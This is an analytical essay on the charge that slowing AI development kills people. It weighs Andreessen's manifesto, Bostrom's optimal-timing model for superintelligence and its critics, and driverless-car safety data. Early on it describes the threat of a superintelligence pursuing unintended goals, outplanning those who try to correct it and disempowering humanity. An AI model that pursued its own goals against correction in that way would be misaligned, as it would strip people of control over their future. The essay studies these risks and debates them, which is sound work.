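# The charge that slowing AI development kills people

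## What the charge says and whom it answers

Some people charge that slowing AI development kills people. They expect advanced AI to prevent a great many deaths, and they hold anyone who delays it responsible for the people who die in the meantime. The best-known statement of the charge is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. He wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives ..."

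Just before those sentences, Andreessen names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as common causes of death that AI can fix. He doesn't estimate how many people AI would save, or by when, and he cites no sources, instead listing "patron saints" whose work the reader should look up. His wording is also loose in ways that matter. "Any deceleration" covers both a two-week delay at one company and a permanent worldwide ban. He doesn't say who prevented the AI from existing, and so doesn't say who committed the murder. He also combines a prediction (delay will cost lives) with a verdict (delay is murder), although a reader could accept the prediction and reject the verdict.

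### The enemies and the early readers

Near the end of the essay, under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He thinks a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has run for sixty years under a dozen names. The first he lists is "existential risk", the usual term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Others include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the name technology companies give to their work against abuse on their services. The people who hold these ideas come across as victims. Andreessen calls them "captured" and thinks they suffer from resentment and rage. He promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted and to help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

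So he proposes persuading opponents and doesn't call for harming anyone, but his tone is less gentle than that suggests. In the same section he describes deceleration and depopulation as a "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites" for, among other things, more suffering and death, and he accuses credentialed experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives". He is therefore criticizing people as well as ideas.

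Several early readers took the ideas on Andreessen's list of enemies to mean people. VentureBeat reported that he had singled out "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" teams, though his list has only the phrases. Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, counted people who work on "stakeholder capitalism" among the enemies. Headline writers also sharpened his sentence about murder. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* added regulation, a word Andreessen had not used in that passage, and TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* had the blunter "slowing down AI development is murder". A second Axios article, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), was more charitable. It read the quotation marks around the listed concepts as a sign that Andreessen thinks them sound but overextended, and it found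 the essay's argument powerful up to the point where the list begins. It warned that other people who cannot tell reasonable caution from obstruction might use the essay as cover.

Meyer (2023) raised the most useful objections in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what had become of the lives that AI might end. Both questions bear directly on the charge, and Andreessen answers neither in his two sentences. Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, welcomed the manifesto as a case that innovation and economic growth improve people's lives.

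Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When the essay appeared, he sat on the board of Meta, and Forbes put his fortune at around $1.8 billion. Axios pointed out that early investors in AI, including Andreessen, stood to gain more than almost anyone from the technology he was promoting. 404 Media made the related complaint that Andreessen wants markets to settle how society uses AI, and that markets give venture capitalists outsized influence. These are good reasons to check his claim, but they aren't evidence against it, because a count of preventable deaths shouldn't depend on who does the counting. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) discuss the essay.

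### Safety advocates, accelerationists and the kinds of slowdown

Andreessen was answering safety advocates, who campaign for limits on AI development because of its dangers. They most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that nobody knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. If it pursued other goals and could outplan everyone who tried to correct it, it might kill all humans or leave them with no say over their future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates, titled their book about this danger *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

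Milder versions of the fear are common among researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. Jacob Coxon gave a starker warning when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He said that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die" (quoted in LaBossiere 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*).

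"Slowdown" covers very different proposals:

- One company holds back a model of its own while it works on safety.
- Several companies agree to move more slowly together. Alexander explains the 2026 slogan "pace the frontier" in these terms.
- A government requires tests or licences, which may slow development whether or not lawmakers meant them to.
- States agree by treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe. The campaign group PauseAI wants a halt of this kind.
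- States ban superintelligence outright, as the group Stop AI demands.

A slowdown can also be broad or narrow. A cap on the largest general-purpose systems need not affect a program that reads medical scans. Meyer's question about medicine relies on this distinction.

Much then depends on whether a pause would stay short. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) doubts that it would in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without funding. The post's inverted slogan, "if no one builds it, everyone dies", is a late-2026 form of the charge that keeps the deaths but drops the word "murder". Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the worry close to crazy. She compares it to a person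 on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again, and thinks that nobody will forget the technology if it is really so valuable. The disagreement enormously changes how many lives a pause would be expected to lose. A one-year delay would lose roughly the lives that AI would have saved in a year, whereas the losses from a pause that never ended would keep growing.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". (A violent far-right movement uses the same name but is unrelated.) Many accelerationists belong to a loose online movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". Its adherents generally think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible and trust competing firms to handle it better than regulators would. Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle,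 and 404 Media saw the movement's language in his essay, with good accelerationists set against evil "decels" (decelerationists). Accelerationists also use "doomer" as an insult for people who expect catastrophe. Four months before that essay, Andreessen wrote another of nearly 7,000 words that dismissed doomers' fears as an "irrational" moral panic (Fortune, 2023).

Axios described a group of critics, many of them academics, who dismiss both accelerationists and safety advocates as "AI hype" and would rather talk about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They object to the premise both sides share, that AI is powerful enough to decide the fate of civilisation. Without that premise, neither the promised rescue nor the predicted extinction looks very likely.

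The division between the camps has also changed since 2023. By September 2026, several heads of AI companies were calling for slower development, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Andreessen's charge covers "any deceleration", so it applies to them too.

### Why it is a counter-charge

Safety advocates are also accused of inciting violence by predicting everyone's death. This accusation became prominent in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the technology industry's supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley blamed AI's detractors for creating a climate of fear. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the Yudkowsky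 and Soares title. Garry's List, a site hostile to the movement, pointed to Stop AI's description of its protests as a way to slow OpenAI "in their attempted murder of everyone". According to *AI Populism Turns Violent* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026), Andreessen held that people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence.

Some replies were flat denials. *You can't trust violence*, by a safety advocate, condemned the attack and called the attempt to blame those who warn about AI a "ridiculous double standard". Others answered that the accusers talk the same way. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said that accelerationists had also threatened and called for violence, on the theory that AI can cure disease and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. "The rhetoric is the same all around," he concluded.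 This reply makes Andreessen's claim, that people who slow AI companies down are already responsible for deaths, a counter-charge against the camp that says those companies are risking everyone's death.

The reply partly rebuts an accusation by the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued, again by The AI Daily Brief's account, that only the movement for a pause habitually calls people like him murderers and traitors. Andreessen had published his sentence about murder two and a half years before. But Ball was talking about abuse aimed at individuals, and Andreessen named nobody. Andreessen's own standard from 2026 is a stronger objection to his conduct. If preachers are responsible for what their followers do, then someone who tells a large audience that delay is murder would be responsible if a reader attacked a safety advocate. He could point to his promise of persuasion, but most of the safety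 advocates he blames have condemned violence much more plainly.

Commentators on both sides of American politics call such speech "stochastic terrorism". They mean mass communication that stirs up unknown listeners to attacks that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove 2024) traces this definition to a 2011 blog post. Scholars disagree about whether the speaker must intend the violence. Angove would reserve the label for false or misleading demonisation, because otherwise it could apply to anyone who truthfully described a threat.

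### Three ways the charge could be right or wrong

"The same all around" is ambiguous, because the counter-charge might resemble doom rhetoric in one respect and not in another. Mowshowitz defends the statement that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies, because it asserts a cause and an effect, but he urges his own side to stop calling people murderers, even where they believe the word is accurate. One of Andreessen's two sentences makes a causal claim, and the other makes an accusation of murder.

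Whether deceleration "will cost lives" is a factual question that depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how soon, which kinds of slowdown would delay its life-saving uses, and how many people faster development might kill. Someone can think the claim is true of a twenty-year ban but false, or trivial, of a six-week delay.

In ordinary use, a murderer kills a person wrongfully and on purpose, so a death toll alone does not show murder. Someone who lobbies for a pause does not want the cancer patient to die, and would say the aim is to keep that patient and everyone else alive. Still, a person who stops a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer does something much worse than fail to help, so the accusation is not simply a confusion. But it depends on the claim that delaying an invention is like holding back the lifeguard, and Andreessen gives no argument for that claim.

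Whether the framing provokes or excuses hostility is a separate question from whether it is true. Wright distinguishes two claims that the accusers in April tended to conflate: that speech can make violence more likely, and that the speaker is morally responsible for what a stranger does. It is reasonable to make the first claim without accepting the second. Hostility can also take forms other than violence. A person who believes that campaigners for a pause are killing people may never think of hurting them but still conclude that they should be taken to court.

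## Counting the deaths that delay would cause

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If AI could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would seem to cause 62 million deaths, and delaying it by six weeks about 7 million. These are the largest figures Andreessen could have given for delays of those lengths.

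A count of the deaths caused by delay is too large if it includes everyone who dies during the delay, whether or not AI would have saved them. Such a count also leaves out anyone the delay might save. If safety researchers use the extra time to make a catastrophe less likely, a fair count has to subtract the number of lives this is expected to save.

### A fuller count

A better estimate looks like this:

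> net deaths from delay = (deaths per day × share AI could prevent × probability that it would × days by which the benefit arrives later) − (fall in the risk of extinction × world population)

The share of deaths AI could prevent is close to 100% only if AI can stop ageing, since most people who die today die of age-related illness. The probability has to account for whether the treatments work, whether patients get them, and whether the AI leaves the patients alive. The number of days of delay may be much smaller than the length of the slowdown, or even zero, if the slowdown doesn't affect the AI that does medical work.

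If AI had an even chance of preventing half of all deaths, getting that benefit a year late would cause about 15.5 million expected deaths before any subtraction, a quarter of the crude figure.

The subtraction can easily be larger than that. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 62 million is roughly 0.8% of humanity. Even if AI were certain to prevent every death, a year's delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.2%. In the half-and-half example, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough.

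Nobody can measure the risk of extinction precisely enough for the break-even figure to settle whether a particular delay is worthwhile, but the figure does show that the two camps disagree about how large the risk is. A year of safety research can't remove 0.8 percentage points of risk if the total is only 0.5%, but if the total is 20%, the year needs to remove only a twenty-fifth of it to justify the delay. An accelerationist and a safety advocate could therefore value a cancer patient's life equally and still reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

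Delay also has to reduce total risk, not just the risk from AI. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, superintelligence could protect people against other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, and delay leaves people exposed to these dangers for longer. Delay therefore tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

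Counting lives instead of years of life favours speed. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young, so counting years would usually put the break-even below 0.8 points. The exception is the scenario in Bostrom's paper, where AI ends ageing and an 80-year-old therefore has as many years to lose as a child.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom's position is unexpected because his earlier work did much to persuade people that superintelligence might kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the new paper "a bit of a shock" to those who knew Bostrom for that work. The blog Marginal Revolution shared the paper's abstract in February 2026, in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

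Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death but could give the patient many more years. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Some safety advocates compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which he thinks is wrong because it treats the alternative as safe. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," Bostrom writes. The post by wolajacy used the same inversion as a slogan months later.

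He works throughout from a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left (life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is around 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

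> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The prize is 35 times what people have now, so a 1-in-35 chance of winning it is enough.

The general rule is to launch if

> *x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. A smaller prize brings the threshold down sharply. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, and life was no better in other ways, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. It would be 67% if life also became twice as good, and 93% if it became ten times as good.

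The 97% figure is easy to misuse in an argument about slowdowns. It compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, and few people want it never to be built. Bostrom himself notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually. The figure is an argument against giving up the technology for good, but it can't show that a one-year pause would cause deaths.

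### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore goes on to ask when to launch. He supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. Expected years of life, if the launch comes at time *t*, are

> E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Here p₀ is the risk if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (for a yearly cut of g, r = −ln(1 − g)). The best moment to launch is

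> t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In plain terms, it is worth waiting while the risk of catastrophe is falling faster than people are dying who would otherwise have lived to enjoy a success. This is the same trade as the 0.8-point break-even, with small adjustments for the chance that the launch fails anyway and for the few deaths that would continue after a success.

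The table below shows some of Bostrom's results. Each column gives the risk of an immediate launch, and each row gives the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
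| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come with middling or slow progress. If safety work is very fast, it finishes soon, and if it is hopeless, there is nothing to wait for. (At a 99% risk with no progress at all, the answer changes from "at once" to "never".)

These results contradict Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" causes deaths, even though Bostrom assumes a moral view and a benefit from AI that both favour speed. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people alive today would lose expected years of life from an immediate launch. Andreessen would be right if the risk started at 5% and fell equally slowly. Whether delay causes deaths therefore depends on the initial risk and how fast it falls, and he discusses neither.

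Bostrom next changes his assumptions about what people value. In the case with a 20% risk and a 10% yearly cut, the best delay starts at 8.1 months. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, which weakens the reason to hurry by making distant centuries count for less, and the best delay rises to 2.6 years. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which strengthens the reason to hurry, and the best delay falls to zero. Finally, he adds aversion to risk, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and the best delay becomes 1.1 years.

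Those shifts are modest, but others are large. With a starting risk of 50% and a yearly cut of 1%, the best delay is zero in the basic model, 29.1 years with discounting, zero again once life is twice as good, and 4.4 years with risk aversion. A reader who doesn't know which preferences to assume learns very little from that row.

The best delay also ends before AI is safe in the ordinary sense. With risk aversion, a starting risk of 50%, and risk falling by 10% of its current level each year, the best delay lasts 8.4 years, and at launch there is still a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

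### Why a late pause does best

In the more elaborate models, the pace of safety work changes over time. Until superintelligence can be built, researchers can only work with weaker systems. Once a developer has built it but not released it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes that this brings rapid progress at first, with the risk falling at annual rates of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

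In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once it arrives, the best pause before release is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 4.5 years if it is 95%. The first two pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, since the first burst of progress lasts 3.6 months and the first two phases together last 1.3 years. The finding that a short pause is best therefore depends heavily on the schedule Bostrom chose, which he offers as plausible but does not support with measurements. If the burst lasted three years, the best pause would probably be longer too.

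Bostrom also considers a planner who can choose the speed of development before superintelligence arrives. The best plan is then often to speed up development. In the same five-year scenario, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than the default if the risk today is 20%, and 4.5 years later if it is 95%.

A last variation adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Developers can then launch early if the results are good and hold back if they aren't. In the five-year scenario, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where superintelligence is already available, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Bostrom stresses that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

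Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before using it fully. Häggström calls the paper accelerationist, which fits the first half of the phrase better than the second. Someone who followed the advice would object to a slowdown today but might support one just when AI companies have the strongest commercial reasons to refuse. Bostrom adds that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a clumsy pause could backfire, for example by coming too early or becoming a permanent ban.

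### The death rate is too high

Bostrom's formula needs a single death rate for the years before launch. He picks 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of 1/40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people face a low risk of death for decades and a high one near the end. About 0.76% of humanity actually dies each year, less than a third of the model's rate. For 8.2 billion people, the model's rate implies about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting, whereas the paper's own figure of 170,000 a day gives 62 million.

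This greatly overstates the harm of waiting, at least for delays of a few years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today would climb as they aged, but the best delay is still a matter of years.

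The correction matters at lower risks too. Many of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more. If the risk of extinction is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate implies that launching at once is best, while the real rate implies waiting between four and five years, or a little less after allowing for ageing.

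This affects the part of the paper that is relevant to a temporary slowdown, but not the 97% threshold, which depends only on the averages of 40 and 1,400 years.

### What if superintelligence doesn't end ageing?

The 1,400-year figure is also an assumption. Bostrom told a critic on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, that he picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to answer people who claim that even a fairly small AI risk must shorten our lives. He also said that, in his fuller models, even lifespans of a billion years wouldn't make an immediate launch best in every case.

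A much shorter lifespan makes a big difference, however. Bostrom gives the 33% threshold for a gain of 20 years but doesn't work out the best delay. If life expectancy after launch is 60 years instead of 1,400, and his other assumptions are unchanged, his formula gives a best delay of almost 11 years for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. So the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence stopping ageing soon enough to help people now alive, not just curing the main diseases of old age one by one.

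The death count also assumes that AI would help most people. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that if only billionaires received the treatments, the average lifespan would barely rise. Bostrom's model has only two outcomes, a long life for everyone or death for everyone. Other commenters thought he had left out futures worse than death, in which whoever controls the AI keeps everyone else in servitude.

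Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom tests an extreme version, where the death rate drops to 1/1,400 before the launch. With superintelligence available now, a starting risk of 50%, and fairly slow later safety work, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is. The complaint is fair, since he in effect sets the chance at zero in his main results. When another commenter brought up cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later), Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits acceptable. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence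 might speed up that medicine, which he took as one more reason to pause late rather than early.

The best launch date depends on a person's age and health, which averages hide. An old or very ill person has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so someone of 85 may die during the delay that is best for a healthy 25-year-old. Bostrom points out that the best date overall moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because grandchildren also want their grandparents to live.

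### Future people

The largest omission, which is deliberate, is everyone who would have lived after an extinction. On a person-affecting view, their loss doesn't count, and extinction is bad because it kills the 8.2 billion people alive now.

Bostrom used to include future people in this calculation. "Astronomical Waste", his 2003 article, argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction, because so many people could live in the future if humanity survives. Häggström quotes a 2013 version of the argument, in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point" at no less than 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. By this reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about a millionth of the 0.8 percentage points needed when only living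 people count.

So Bostrom's two answers differ mainly because he counts different people in each. Häggström acknowledges that Bostrom has not become more optimistic about AI. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one element in a better view, and he wanted to see what it implies on its own. He had planned a companion analysis that included future generations, but he set it aside and warned that it "might never get done".

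Someone who cares about humanity's survival can still accept some risk from AI. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger of deploying superintelligence against the other catastrophes it might prevent. In the model, the best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from those other catastrophes. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and worried that selfish actors would accept even more. A few percent is far below the 20% risk at which launching goes ahead in some of Bostrom's scenarios.

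Most people are probably somewhere between the two views, and a small move away from Bostrom's is enough to change his results. One LessWrong reader reran the basic model on the supposition that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20% case, the best delay went from 8 months to 11 years, and people still had 1,008 expected years of life instead of 1,120. Every delay in the table grew by at least four years, so an immediate launch was never the answer. (The same reader found a misprint. For a 95% risk and a 1% yearly cut, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years where his formula gives 31.4.)

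By coincidence, this result is within 0.3 years of the results for the real death rate and the shorter lifespan. But the three changes are independent, and each is easier to defend than the assumption it replaces. Bostrom's short waits at moderate levels of risk are much less secure than his many tables make them look.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the choice of moral view had decided the answer in advance. Anyone who assumes that humanity should gamble on immortality for the present generation, and that only AI can provide it, will conclude that humanity should gamble on AI. He added that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked everything on a tiny chance of living forever, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

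Bostrom answered that governments already care little about people who might live thousands of years from now or about foreigners alive today, so his view is broader than the one they act on. That is true, but as Habryka replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone now alive dies content. Hardly any voters or politicians seem indifferent in that way.

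### Whose decision it is

Existing people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. In a LessWrong comment, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now, and that the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis he had postponed.

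Häggström makes the same objection more forcefully. He suggests that if ordinary people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. An advocate of Bostrom's calculation could say that such people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers that reply paternalistic, and unattractively so when the AI may kill everyone.

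Häggström's main complaint is about consent. A heart patient chooses to have the operation and is the only one who dies if it goes wrong, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and he would accept a solid majority. Bostrom doesn't mention consent in the paper. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can analyse a decision without settling who should make it, and that the actual outcome will probably come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

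This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic but a poor one of the surgery comparison, which makes a decision imposed on billions of people look like a private medical choice. A pause would also be imposed without consent, since dying patients haven't agreed to it any more than healthy people have agreed to a launch. The two aren't quite equal, because a society can end a mistaken pause but can't undo an extinction. Ending the pause would still come too late for the patients who died during it.

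Häggström and Kulveit also accuse Bostrom of setting up a "motte and bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. They expect people to repeat the surgery metaphor as a reason to speed up, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one moral view. He conceded to Kulveit that readers may well use the paper that way. Some of its wording makes this more likely. The conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating the condition that only existing people count. The introduction to the version on his website says it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, where the LessWrong copy has the more accurate "becomes plausible".

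At least one of the objections fails. A commenter worried that the model would recommend delay forever, because people would still have an average of 40 years left to live when they ran it again a year later. But safety research would have lowered the risk by then, so the recommended wait would be a year shorter and the launch date would not change.

The same commenter made a better point about the 97% threshold. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. The go/no-go model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it is arguably better than the first because some humans are certain to survive.

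Bostrom replied that he had never offered 97% as an acceptable risk. The simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch would raise average life expectancy up to that level of risk. It doesn't account for how the gains are shared or for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are the same on every measure. He counts the deaths that come with waiting among its "costs" but doesn't accuse anyone of causing them.

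## Which life-saving uses a slowdown would hold back

A slowdown can kill people only by delaying something useful, so the harm depends largely on what it slows. A frontier slowdown delays the training of the most powerful general-purpose models, while a limit on uses keeps a particular product, such as a driverless taxi or a program that reads X-rays, from people who would benefit from it.

Safety advocates mostly ask for slowdowns at the frontier, and none of the proposals described here is aimed at robotaxis or cancer screening. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws want companies to agree to pace "increasingly powerful models until safety research catches up", according to *Lawmakers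 Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models but is open to federal law overriding them on everyday matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

### From a rule to a death

A city's ban on driverless taxis kills someone if the taxis are safer than the drivers who replace them, a company was ready to run them there, and at least one of the extra crashes is fatal. This causal chain is short, and researchers can check most of it with existing data.

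The path from a frontier slowdown to a death is much longer. A company starts training a model later than planned. The delay has to hold back abilities that matter for medicine, which it won't do if researchers make up the time or a rival's model can do the same work. Scientists then have to find some treatment later than they otherwise would, regulators have to approve it later, and a patient it would have saved has to die in the meantime, though nobody can yet identify the treatment or the patient.

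Deaths at the end of a long chain of causes are just as real, and there could be far more of them, because a general model might speed up work on every disease at once. The evidence is therefore strongest for the uses where the fewest lives are at stake.

Some safety measures can hold back medicine without being aimed at it. Anthropic has paused some model launches, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A paused launch withholds a finished model from everyone, including doctors and biologists, so it affects patients sooner than a delay in training does. Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons can also block vaccine researchers. People who propose such measures should say how they would deal with these effects.

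### Driverless cars

Car crashes, one of Andreessen's examples, kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 2% of everyone who dies.

The classic argument against waiting comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, the early policy saved more American lives in every scenario, and in many it saved more than half a million. Slightly safer cars start saving a few people immediately, and the fleet can grow while the technology improves.

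This supports Andreessen's view of limits on how AI is used, at least where regulators demand near-perfection. It doesn't carry over to superintelligence. When a dangerous flaw in an early car kills some people, engineers fix it in the rest of the fleet, but the kind of flaw that safety advocates fear in an early superintelligence would leave nobody alive to fix it.

Kalra and Groves had to imagine how safe self-driving cars would be, but the cars now have a long driving record. In September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (relayed in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). The cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and their advantage was larger still for crashes involving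 pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

The figure of 841 avoided crashes is an estimate. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance. Only the 185 crashes actually happened, and Loupia advises caution about the method. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars with bad brakes, so a sober person in a new car would gain less from switching to a Waymo.

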